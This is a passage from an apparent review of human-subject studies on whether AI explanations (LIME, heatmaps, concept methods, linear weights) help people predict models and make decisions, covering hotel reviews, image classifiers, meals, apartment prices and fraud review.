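Some of the students said that when predicting, they struggled to remember what they had learned from the examples. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used a test that relied less on memory and gave people much more contact with the classifier. Its 173 Mechanical Turk workers worked with classifiers that distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are right only about 60% of the time on this task, while the classifiers, a simple linear model and the neural network BERT, were right 88% and 90% of the time. Participants' own knowledge of which reviews were fake was therefore of little help.

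For each review, a worker first guessed the classifier's output, then had three minutes to edit the review to make the classifier less confident. The worker could see the output change with every edit. The edits had to preserve the guest's experience, so workers could replace "My husband and I" with "We" but could not invent rude staff. Workers did a test review after every two training reviews, for a total of 30 reviews. Some groups saw highlighted words during training, but no group saw them on test reviews. On average, each worker saw the classifier's output for 225 different texts.

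Even so, no explanation clearly improved people's guesses. The table gives the results for BERT. Integrated gradients uses gradients to score words. The last two rows use a linear model that Arora and colleagues trained to imitate BERT on 13,700 other hotel reviews. It gave the same output as BERT on 88% of them.

| Explanation during training | BERT's output guessed correctly | Test reviews whose label people managed to change | Average fall in BERT's confidence on test reviews |
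|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Word weights from the imitation model | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| The same, plus a list of the 40 most telling words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

The guesses were about as accurate as one would expect from people who knew nothing about BERT. Someone who spots fake reviews 60% of the time will agree with a classifier that is right 90% of the time on about 58% of reviews, if the person's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. The measure probably understates what people learned, because it averages every guess in the session, including those that workers made before seeing any explanations.

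The results for editing were different. People who had studied the list of 40 words, 20 for each label, changed the label of 31.6% of test reviews, two and a half times as many as people without explanations. This advantage is well outside the range of chance, but the advantage from word weights alone is just within it. LIME and integrated gradients did not help people once the explanations were removed. People who had seen the linear classifier's true weights during training lowered its confidence on test reviews by a further 3 points. This effect is described as significant in the paper's text, but the interval in its table of estimates is −0.2 to 6.0, which includes zero.

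Arora and colleagues suggest that editing is a more sensitive measure because it requires less knowledge. Predicting a label requires a person to judge how all the words in a review add up, whereas lowering the classifier's confidence only requires them to know a few words that it associates with fake reviews and remove them. The editing task is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of counterfactual simulation, which Hase and Bansal had replaced with prepared edits because these are easier to use at scale.

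Unlike the other explanations, the list of words also described the classifier as a whole. LIME's highlights on one review may not help people predict the classifier's output on the next, which will contain other words. This could also be why LIME helped Hase and Bansal's students with tables but not clearly with text. Every row of a table has the same columns, so a weight learned from one person's record is likely to be useful for another's. Neither experiment tested this possibility directly.

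### Studies since then

Later tests have not always kept the controls. *InterroLang* (2023) describes a chat program that answers questions about text classifiers. Six people, four of whom wrote the paper, guessed the classifiers' outputs after consulting about four explanations per input. Accuracy ranged from 84% to 95% across the types of explanation, but nobody guessed without explanations, and the explanations were for the same inputs that people were tested on. When participants had used counterfactual examples, they guessed right 85% of the time but called those examples helpful in only 25% of cases. The other explanations or the text itself presumably contributed more to the correct guesses.

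Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, reported much larger gains than Hase and Bansal did. Their system explains a label with a few themes it finds in the text, such as "unpleasant taste" in a beer review. With these explanations, 24 Prolific participants predicted the labels of beer reviews with 98.3% accuracy, compared with 80.8% without them. For news articles, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 86.7%.

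The study includes a comparison without explanations but lacks two other controls. Participants saw the explanation of the item they were predicting, including how much each theme contributed to each label, so they could often read off the answer. The models were also right on 80% to 90% of the items, so people could predict well just by classifying the text correctly. A rival method's results suggest that the explanations revealed a lot about the answer. When Sun and colleagues asked people to find the odd one out among four examples of a theme, participants managed it only half the time for this method's beer themes. Yet its explanations raised prediction accuracy on beer reviews to 95.0%, so people could apparently predict very well from themes they had trouble recognising.

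Two studies from 2026 used stricter designs and reached mixed results. Bin Rawshan and colleagues, who found rules better than weights for prediction on mushroom data, also tested wine data. There, with the explanation hidden, people who had learned weights predicted 72.3% of outputs correctly, against 63.9% for people who had learned rules. They also succeeded more often in changing the output by changing an attribute (43.6% against 26.8%). The better format thus depended on the data, as LIME's usefulness may have done in 2020.

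Bin Rawshan and colleagues dealt with prior knowledge by calling the outputs "Type 1" and "Type 2", so that participants could not answer by judging whether a mushroom looked poisonous. But every participant saw explanations in some of the trials. The experiment therefore compares explanation formats and shows how well people remember them, but not how people would have done without any explanation.

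In interviews beforehand, 24 students described how they used the explanations. Some of those shown weights did rough multiplication, while others ignored the numbers and remembered only whether an attribute pushed the output up or down. When asked to change an output, some students just repeated the change they had made in the previous trial. Shortcuts like this help explain why people do worse when they have to edit an input than when they only have to predict the output.

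Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked how faithful an explanation has to be to help. Their 200 Prolific participants, all with university degrees, saw wavy lines with one section highlighted and predicted whether an AI would put each line in class A or class B. The AI was imaginary, and its rule was that a line belonged to class A if it had a certain added peak and to class B if it had a dip instead. The highlighting showed where to look but not whether the line had a peak or a dip. For some groups, the researchers shifted the highlighting so that it covered only part of the correct section.

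| Share of the highlighting in the right place | Average accuracy on 20 test lines | Agreed that they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | not given in the text |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Guessing would give 50%, so highlighting that was 70% correct was barely better than none, though the experiment had no group without highlighting to confirm this. The difference in results between highlighting that was 100% correct and 85% correct could be due to chance. Even with perfect highlighting, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 lines correctly, and many of the others stayed near chance.

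With about 50 people in each group, the experiment also shows how ratings relate to prediction in more detail than Hase and Bansal could. When the highlighting was fully correct, people who rated the explanations higher also tended to predict better, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43. In the other groups the correlations were mostly close to zero. If this holds elsewhere, ratings are least informative when an explanation is partly wrong, and users of a real system usually cannot tell whether it is.

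Baer and colleagues also asked participants to describe the pattern the AI used. Of the 23 good predictors who had perfect highlighting, 12 mentioned peaks and dips, 9 described something else, such as the overall trend of the line, and 2 reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have known the rule but failed to put it into words, while others may have learned to respond to the shape under the highlighting without working out what the AI was doing. Both groups would get the same high score on a prediction test.

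## Predicting an image classifier from heatmaps

The highlighting in Baer and colleagues' experiment showed people where to look but not what to look for. Heatmaps of real classifiers have the same limitation. They colour the parts of a photograph that counted most towards the classifier's output. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Julien Colin, Thomas Fel and colleagues measured how much heatmaps help people predict what an image classifier will output. They recruited 1,150 people online, far more than took part in any of the prediction tests on text or tables.

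### Training, testing and the usefulness score

The experiment used forward simulation in three sessions. In the training part of each session, participants saw images with the classifier's outputs and heatmaps, and tried to work out what rule it followed. In the test part, they predicted its output for new images shown without heatmaps so that, as in Hase and Bansal's test, they could not get the answer from an explanation.

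Each of the three image sets had eight groups, with an average of about 48 recruits per group. Six groups trained with heatmaps from different attribution methods. A baseline group trained without heatmaps, and a control group saw heatmaps unrelated to how the classifier worked, in case people pay more attention when they have something extra to look at.

The researchers called their measure of usefulness Utility:

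Utility = average accuracy with explanations / average accuracy of the baseline group

For example, one group trained with GradCAM, a method that draws a coarse heatmap from the gradients in a late layer of the network. The group predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of outputs correctly in the three sessions, an average of 82.5%. The baseline group averaged 61.6%, so Utility was 82.5 / 61.6 = 1.34. A score of 1 means the heatmaps made no difference. The highest possible score depends on the baseline: it was 1.62 for this image set but only 1.33 for another where the baseline group averaged 75.2%, so scores from different image sets are not directly comparable.

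### Wolves, leaves and foxes

One classifier, which distinguished huskies from wolves, was deliberately biased. Ribeiro and colleagues had devised it to test LIME, training it on photographs in which the wolves stood on snow and the huskies did not, so it learned to recognise snow. Another sorted leaves from a collection made for research on fossil plants, a task too hard for people without training. The last had to distinguish red foxes from kit foxes in everyday photographs, and the researchers used it to test whether people could understand a classifier's mistakes.

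*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the accuracy for each session. The table shows the averages over the three sessions, with Utility in brackets.

| Shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmaps | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated heatmaps | 58.6% (0.95) | 76.7% (1.02) | 56.1% (0.94) |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 65.6% (1.06) | 84.8% (1.13) | 60.0% (1.00) |
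| Gradients times input | 65.7% (1.06) | 79.6% (1.05) | 56.7% (0.95) |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% (1.15) | 83.4% (1.11) | 58.7% (0.98) |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 74.0% (1.20) | 85.0% (1.13) | 55.6% (0.93) |
| Occlusion (covering parts of the image) | 74.9% (1.22) | 82.6% (1.10) | 55.4% (0.92) |
| GradCAM | 82.5% (1.34) | 82.6% (1.10) | 53.7% (0.90) |

Heatmaps helped most with the planted bias. Someone who repeatedly sees the ground highlighted instead of the animal can guess that the background affects the classifier's prediction. People who trained with GradCAM did better after one session than the baseline group did after three.

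On leaves, people learned a lot from the examples alone. The baseline group rose from 70.1% in the first session to 78.6% in the third, even though few of its members could have named the plants. The six heatmap groups led by an average of 11 points in the first session but only 4.5 in the third. So part of the benefit was that people learned sooner what they would have learned from examples anyway. On huskies and wolves, the advantage did not shrink.

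No method beat the baseline on foxes. The researchers attribute this to heatmaps showing where the important pixels are but not what the classifier responds to in them. Snow is easy to recognise once a heatmap highlights it, but a highlighted fox's face could mean that the classifier responds to the ears or to the fur.

### Whether a formula could replace the participants

The researchers also compared Utility with automatic faithfulness scores, which typically work like comprehensiveness but delete pixels instead of words. The scores were poor predictors of how much a method helped people. This is unsurprising if the researchers are right about the foxes, because a heatmap can correctly mark the face as decisive without helping anyone predict how the model will classify the next fox.

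The best method also varied between sets of images. GradCAM had the highest Utility on huskies and wolves and the lowest on foxes, while plain gradients tied for last on huskies and wolves but came first or joint first on the other two sets. Some of these differences are small and could be due to chance, but a formula that always ranked the methods in the same order would have been wrong on at least one set.

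Two other experiments also found that automatic scores are poor predictors of human performance. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked people to judge whether a classifier's label was right, and compared their accuracy with three common scores for heatmaps. The highest correlation was 0.22, and most were close to zero. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, found near-zero correlations between similar scores and people's confidence in a prediction. However, the scores in both experiments measure how much a heatmap overlaps with a box that people drew around the object. This is closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness, so the experiments add little to the evidence about faithfulness scores.

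*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024) instead trains a program on people's ratings of heatmaps and other explanations. The program's score predicts which explanations people will prefer, which may not be the ones that help them predict a classifier's output.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

HIVE (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations) instead tests whether people can use explanations to tell a classifier's correct predictions from its mistakes. Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each. Most of the studies were about bird species, which few lay people can identify, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

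They tested GradCAM and three classifiers that produce their own explanations. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image, and its heatmap shows that evidence. ProtoPNet matches parts of the image to prototypes, which are patches from training photographs, and ProtoTree arranges these comparisons in a decision tree.

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible species and picked the correct one, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

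| Birds | GradCAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that people believed | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions that people believed | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Right species picked from four, classifier correct | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Right species picked from four, classifier wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | not tested | not tested |

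People believed most of the wrong predictions, whichever explanation they saw. With GradCAM, they believed wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust even when the prediction is wrong. The agreement task alone cannot establish that, because no group judged predictions without explanations, and people may tend to answer "correct" with or without them. Nguyen and colleagues included such a group and found that people tended to accept the classifier's labels more often when they saw explanations of its prediction.

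BagNet is further evidence that a faithful explanation can be hard to use. It always predicts the species whose heatmap contains the most evidence, so participants could identify its output just by finding the reddest of four heatmaps. They did so only 50.4% of the time when BagNet was correct and 30.0% when it was wrong, presumably because the heatmaps looked so alike.

Participants valued the explanations anyway. On average, they would have switched to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. On a scale where 3 means "fair" and 4 means "good", their ratings of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 after they learned how they had scored.

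The results for prototypes are open to dispute. Kim and colleagues simplified both methods after pilot studies. With ProtoTree, participants saw the model's earlier decisions and made only the last two themselves. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that participants do not follow the process the model uses, because HIVE sorts the prototypes by class and hides how strongly each one matched, and that people's fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable. The tests were cheap, with one GradCAM study of 50 people costing $70.

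In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, 320 lay people saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. On images of everyday things, people who saw only the confidence score were right 72.4% of the time, and those who also saw GradCAM heatmaps were right 72.6% of the time. A third group saw heatmaps from a program that highlights the most eye-catching object without using the classifier, and scored 72.1%. The group that saw three similar photographs from the training data did better, at 76.1%. Eleven machine learning researchers also did better with similar photographs (76.7%) than with GradCAM (68.0%), but each group had only five or six people.

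On dog breeds, people did worse with similar photographs (57.2%) than with the confidence score alone (61.7%), perhaps because lay people cannot tell closely related breeds apart. The classifier was wrong on about two-thirds of the images because the researchers deliberately included many that it had misclassified and others altered to fool it. Anyone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group scored on dogs.

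### Showing what the classifier found

Concept-based explanations try to show what a network has detected in the important areas of an image, which heatmaps do not. Fel and colleagues' method, CRAFT, finds patterns inside a network that recur across many images. It shows each pattern as a set of typical image patches and marks its location in the photograph being explained. In one example, a network misclassified an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. A heatmap showed only which areas mattered, while CRAFT linked those areas to two concepts, dirt and ski pants, which are common in photographs of people shovelling.

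Fel and colleagues repeated the three prediction tests with CRAFT. Average accuracy was 94.5% on huskies and wolves, against 82.5% for the best heatmap. On leaves it was 86.1%, only a point above SmoothGrad, and on foxes it was 52.2%, lower than without any explanation. ACE, an older concept method, scored even lower on foxes, at 47.0%. Heatmaps may have failed on foxes only partly because they lack information about "what". Lay people also have to recognise a concept and see how it differs between two similar animals.

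Fel and colleagues tested whether people can recognise these concepts by giving volunteers an intruder test like the one for topic models, with four image patches from one concept and one from another. The 37 lay people found the intruder 61% of the time and the 36 machine learning experts 70%, compared with 20% for guessing. When CRAFT split the concepts into narrower ones, lay people found the intruder 67% of the time.

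People can pick the right image in an intruder test and still misunderstand the concept. In one item from *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), which tested 72 people, the intruder is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat, so noticing either difference is enough to answer correctly. The study therefore also asked people to name concepts in a word or two. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants match a highlighted concept to one of five candidates, say which candidates they recognise and describe them briefly. The researchers then measure how similar different people's descriptions are.

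In *VisionLogic* (2025), people again predict the classifier, and a control group trains without explanations. The instructions tell people that they are in the control group if they see no explanation, and ask them to try their best. Some in that group may try less hard once they know this, which would make the explanations look better than they are. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar procedure for concepts in text, with language models in place of people.

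### Testing the features inside vision models

Other researchers have tested whether people can understand a model's internal features, without asking them to predict its output. A common test shows people images that activate a feature strongly and images that barely activate it, then asks which of two new images also activates it strongly. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in this test by replacing the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the activation ranking, which contain almost no information about the feature. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for one model and 53.6% for another, because people could rule out an answer by seeing what the feature did not respond to. Correcting for this effect reversed an earlier ranking of the two models.

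In their own tests, participants study a feature through nine images with heatmaps and one artificial image. Some then click where the feature should appear in a new photograph, and others describe it in words. Neither task lets participants find the answer by eliminating a wrong one. A program scores each click against a heatmap of the photograph, giving 50 for a spot of average strength and 100 for the strongest spot.

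The analysis covers 377 Prolific participants and six models. In the clicking test, a model trained on labelled photographs scored 86. Four foundation models of similar size, trained for general use, scored between 71 and 80, and participants' descriptions of these models' features also matched the images less well. Features concentrated in a small area were easier to understand than those spread across the image. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the model with the lowest clicking score, so confidence was again a poor guide to understanding.

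Colin and colleagues also conclude that a model's ability is unrelated to how understandable its features are, but six models are too few to establish this. The correlation between performance at dividing images into regions and how well people's descriptions fitted was −0.77 (p = 0.07), so a substantial trade-off remains possible.

Some recent studies rely on ratings alone. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) asked 16 students whether a feature was interpretable, and they answered "yes", "maybe" or "no". *FaCT* (2025) had 38 people judge concepts with and without heatmaps. If people can be confident about features they have misunderstood, as with DINOv2, these ratings may overstate how much they understand.

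*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) uses people to check automatic descriptions of individual neurons. Participants mark which images contain the thing described, and the researchers compare these marks with the neuron's activity. A simple method limited to a fixed list of concepts did best, ahead of methods that have language models write detailed descriptions. Some of those descriptions fit the images that activate a neuron most strongly but not those that activate it more weakly.

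Two experiments test whether people notice when the concepts an AI displays do not match the scene it has classified. In each of the 60 trials in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), participants judged the AI's decision, inspected the concept images, rated the AI's performance and explained their rating. *When more precision is worse* (2026) used 128 trials, in which the concept images could differ from the scene in distance, direction, action or background. Sessions lasted 1 to 2.5 hours in the first experiment and up to 1.5 hours in the second, compared with about seven minutes for a GradCAM study in HIVE.

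## Predicting the model versus making the decision: meals and apartment prices

Most people who use an AI system see its output and decide whether to act on it, without ever having to predict it. Two sets of experiments tested whether explanations that help people predict a model also help them make such decisions. All participants were lay people, so expertise cannot account for differences between the tasks.

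### The same meals in two tasks

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed the same 24 photographs of meals to two groups of Mechanical Turk workers. An imaginary AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. The researchers scripted it to be right 75% of the time.

The explanations came in two formats. One showed four photographs of meals with known fat content that the AI had classed as similar. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Either format could reveal a mistake by the AI. For a plate of churros with chocolate, the meals shown as similar were sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. One ingredient list named avocado and bacon when the photograph showed apples and beets.

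In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw each meal's true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide, which took about 7 minutes. In the decision experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, which took about 10 minutes. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no help. Everyone who saw explanations had one format for half the meals and the other for the rest.

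| | Predicting the AI | Deciding about the meal |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw explanations | 183 | 65 |
| Format most people preferred | Examples (62%) | Ingredient lists (63%) |
| Format most people trusted more | Examples (58%) | Ingredient lists (65%) |
| Correct answers when the AI was right (examples / lists) | not reported | 78% / 81% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong (examples / lists) | 40% / 41% | 63% / 48% |
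| Correct answers overall | 64% with either format | 74%, with no significant difference between formats |

Preferences reversed between the two tasks. People who had to decide about the meals preferred the format that made them more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that neither prediction tasks nor ratings reliably show how well people will decide.

The evidence against ratings is the stronger of the two, though the effect is modest. Each person saw only about three mistakes with each format, so a difference of 15 percentage points means catching roughly half a mistake more. Studies still commonly use ratings as an outcome. Truss and colleagues found that written explanations of charts raised people's perceived understanding and their trust in the AI, and that people whose perceived understanding rose more also gained more trust. The meal experiments suggest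 that neither increase is a reason to expect better decisions.

The evidence against prediction tests is weaker. People predicted the AI equally well with both formats, so the test missed a difference between them but did not make the worse one look better. The prediction group also preferred to use the AI that gave examples, which was the better format for catching mistakes.

The prediction task may also have been a poor test of prediction. The true fat content was on the screen and the AI was right 75% of the time, so anyone who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would have matched the AI on about 75% of the meals. Participants matched it on 64%. The experiment had no group that predicted without explanations, one of the controls Hase and Bansal insisted on, so it is unclear whether either format helped people predict the AI's answers.

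The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues report that they repeated both experiments with an almost identical set-up and that the same main results were significant, though they give no figures. But the comparison is still between separate experiments that paid people different amounts ($2 and $5), and only 65 people used explanations to make decisions.

Those decisions were no better than the AI's own. People without help were right 46% of the time, which is close to chance. The AI's recommendation alone raised this to 68%, and adding explanations raised it to 74%. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time.

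### Attention and effort

Buçinca and colleagues think the results differ because the tasks demand different amounts of attention. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's output from it, but they can decide about a meal by just accepting the AI's recommendation. People tend to avoid mental effort, even in medical diagnosis, and 61% of the prediction group said the ingredient lists took more thought. This would explain why the prediction group preferred the easier format, and why the decision group often skipped the ingredient lists and accepted the AI's mistakes. It does not explain why the decision group liked the lists better. For that, they suggest that an AI may seem more competent when its explanations take more thought.

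Buçinca and colleagues found some support for this when 11 people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples, as most people in the prediction experiment had. The researchers suspect that having to talk made participants study the explanations. However, graduate students may differ from Mechanical Turk workers in other ways. These participants also agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they saw examples, the opposite of the online result.

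The effort account is plausible but untested. People rated their mental effort in the prediction experiment, so there is no direct evidence that people deciding about meals skipped the lists. It may simply be easier to notice that two pictures differ than to check a list against a picture.

Other research suggests that explanations can increase or reduce over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong. The review *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* cites work in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, whether or not they were correct. It also cites a study that used a cost-benefit framework and found situations in which explanations reduced over-reliance. One possible reason is that people check advice when an explanation makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile. Another remedy is to make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca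 and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made much more accurate final decisions if they had to give their own answer first.

### A small, transparent model of apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had the same people predict a model's output and make decisions with its help. Across four experiments, 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers used a model to help them estimate the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side.

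The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. One version used only the number of bathrooms, worth $350,000 each, and the floor area, worth $1,000 per square foot. The other used these two features and six more, such as the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. The researchers built the two versions to give the same rounded price for all but one of the apartments, so that they could test the effect of presentation alone.

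In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, learning the actual price after each, and were then tested on twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the selling price. A comparison group had no model. The table shows average results for the ten of the twelve test apartments that were ordinary, with dollar figures from the version of the paper published in 2021.

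| Model | Error in predicting the model | Gap between own estimate and the model's | Error in estimating the actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, weights shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
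| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

The small, transparent model was by far the easiest to predict, with 45% lower error than the large, hidden one. Showing the weights helped only when the model was small. People who saw all eight weights of the large model predicted it worse than people who saw none.

Being able to predict the model did not lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, people would have done better to copy the model's price than to adjust it. But those with the small, transparent model followed it no more closely than those with the large, hidden one, even though they said they were slightly more confident in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their own estimates were also no more accurate.

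The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a serious mistake by the model. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even if there is hardly room for it, so the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. People who saw the weights priced it at about $1.43 million on average, closer to the model's inflated price than the $1.30 million average of those who did not. The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who had a model estimated its price less accurately than people without one, and those who saw the weights did worst.

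A second experiment with 750 new participants cut all prices to a tenth, in case New York prices had confused people. The main results were the same.

These experiments are stronger evidence than the meal study that results from prediction tasks and decision tasks can differ. The same people did both tasks, the samples were much larger, and higher prediction accuracy, not just preference, failed to carry over to decisions. A researcher who had run only the prediction task would have chosen the small, transparent model and expected it to help people decide.

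This result may not hold for every decision. Participants saw the model's price before they gave their own, so on ordinary apartments they could do well without understanding the model. People with the two-feature model could also see six features that it ignored, which may have made them trust it less. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested only one kind of model in one domain, and say that results might differ with experts or other models.

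### Why people missed the mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes. The weights might have overloaded people with numbers, so that they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. The prediction task might also have skewed people's own estimates, because their guess at the model's price was still on the screen when they gave their own. Those who understood the model had guessed high for the odd apartments, and this may have pulled their own estimates up. If so, doing well at the simplified task of predicting the model made people's own estimates less accurate.

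In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants priced all twelve apartments before they saw the model, then revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model's price:

Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a model price of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway and scores 0.5. People gave no more weight to the small, transparent model than to the large, hidden one. Calling the large model a "Human Expert" made no difference either. But this time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Pricing each apartment themselves first may have made them look at it more carefully. Similarly, Green and Chen's participants did better when they answered first.

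The last experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-feature model and dropped the prediction task. Half the participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the model's inflated prices, so the prediction task cannot have been the only cause. With the warning, seeing the weights had no significant effect, although people who saw them still tended to stay closer to the model's price for the more unusual of the two invented apartments, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet (p = 0.10). These results fit the idea that people had too many numbers to look at, but the researchers did not track what participants looked at.

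Transparency helped the researchers themselves, who designed the odd apartments by reading the weights and seeing that the model would overvalue bathrooms. Someone who inspects a model before it is used has the time and a reason to look for such faults, which someone pricing one apartment may lack. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore still see good reasons for simple, transparent models. They advise hiding the weights until a user asks for them and warning users about unusual cases.

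### The case for simplified tasks

Decision tasks have their own weakness, because people's decisions depend on much more than whether they understand the model. People also differ in how much they know about food or apartments, how hard they try, and how readily they trust a computer. Baer and colleagues raise this objection to earlier experiments in which people classified birds or styles of architecture with deliberately wrong explanations. Accuracy fell, but people may have changed how they relied on the AI rather than misunderstood it. A prediction task on unfamiliar material removes most of these influences and tests whether an explanation taught people anything about the model.

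Baer and colleagues call prediction "a minimal requirement". They argue that if an explanation cannot help people predict a model under controlled conditions, it is unlikely to improve decisions in practice. On this view, a prediction test can rule out explanations that teach people nothing, but an explanation that passes still needs a test with decisions, as the apartment experiments show.

The filter could sometimes reject a useful explanation. A person who sees that the AI has compared churros to fries has good reason to doubt its recommendation, even if they can't predict what it will decide about the next meal. In the meal experiments, explanations raised the accuracy of decisions from 68% to 74%, although people who used them to predict the AI's answers did worse than if they had just given the true answer. This may be such a case, but the evidence is weak because only 19 people made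 decisions with a recommendation and no explanation.

A simplified task can also resemble the user's decision more closely than prediction does. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) tested people's understanding of a system that makes recommendations to groups. Participants predicted its output, answered counterfactual questions and judged whether an output was correct. They were most accurate at spotting errors, partly because that task had only two possible answers and the others had at least four. Counterfactual questions took nearly two minutes each, prediction about 50 to 60 seconds and error detection under 40 seconds. The paper recommends using several tasks because they gave different results. Error detection is the more natural choice for a system whose users mainly have to catch mistakes.

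Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose starting from the decision instead. They value an explanation by how much it is expected to improve a specified decision, and they separate three quantities:

- the best performance that anyone could achieve with the explanation
- the part of the possible gain that people do not already achieve without it
- the change in people's decisions when they actually receive it

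The apartment experiments show why the distinction is useful. The weights were valuable in principle, because an ideal user could have worked out from them that the model would overprice a third bathroom. But real users who saw the weights made worse decisions. A better display might fix that, but no display could help if the weights contained nothing relevant to the decision.

### Decisions across many studies

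*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites a 2024 survey that found user studies of explanations often had inconsistent results across trust, usability, understanding and task performance.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people made decisions that could be scored as right or wrong. AI advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations over no help, but by only 0.09 over the same kind of advice without explanations. A gain of 0.09 would move an average person to about the 54th percentile of those who saw only the advice.

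Even this figure may be too high. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 and not significant, while in those with the highest risk it was 0.28. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Haag excluded studies in which people predicted a model's output, to keep the studies comparable, so the analysis cannot show whether the explanations that help people predict also help them decide.

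Explanations do seem to help with some decisions. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* reports that lay people judging radiology reports matched the experts' answers more often when they had explanations.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that most decision experiments make explanations look worse than they are, because participants cannot learn when the AI is wrong. They reanalysed 74 studies, comparing people working with an AI against either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. When people had explanations but no feedback on the correct answers, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse. When they had both explanations and feedback, it did 0.30 better, though the uncertainty interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

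Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none compared people with and without it, so the difference may have other causes. But if Berger and colleagues are right, a ten-minute decision task also simplifies real use, because someone who uses an AI at work for months may find out which of its advice was wrong. Yet feedback was not enough in the first experiment, where participants learned the true price of all ten practice apartments and the transparent model still did not help them decide.

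## A test with professionals: fraud analysts reviewing payments

Two experiments at an online retailer tested explanations on professional fraud analysts doing something close to their normal job, so both were application-grounded evaluations. The people who judged meals and priced apartments, by contrast, were recruited online and were doing an unfamiliar task.

### The job

The retailer uses a model to score each card payment from 0 to 1,000 for its risk of fraud. The system automatically approves payments that score below 500 and declines those above 617. Analysts review the ones in between, plus some that the retailer's own rules flag. These make up about one payment in seven, and for most of them the model's score is inconclusive.

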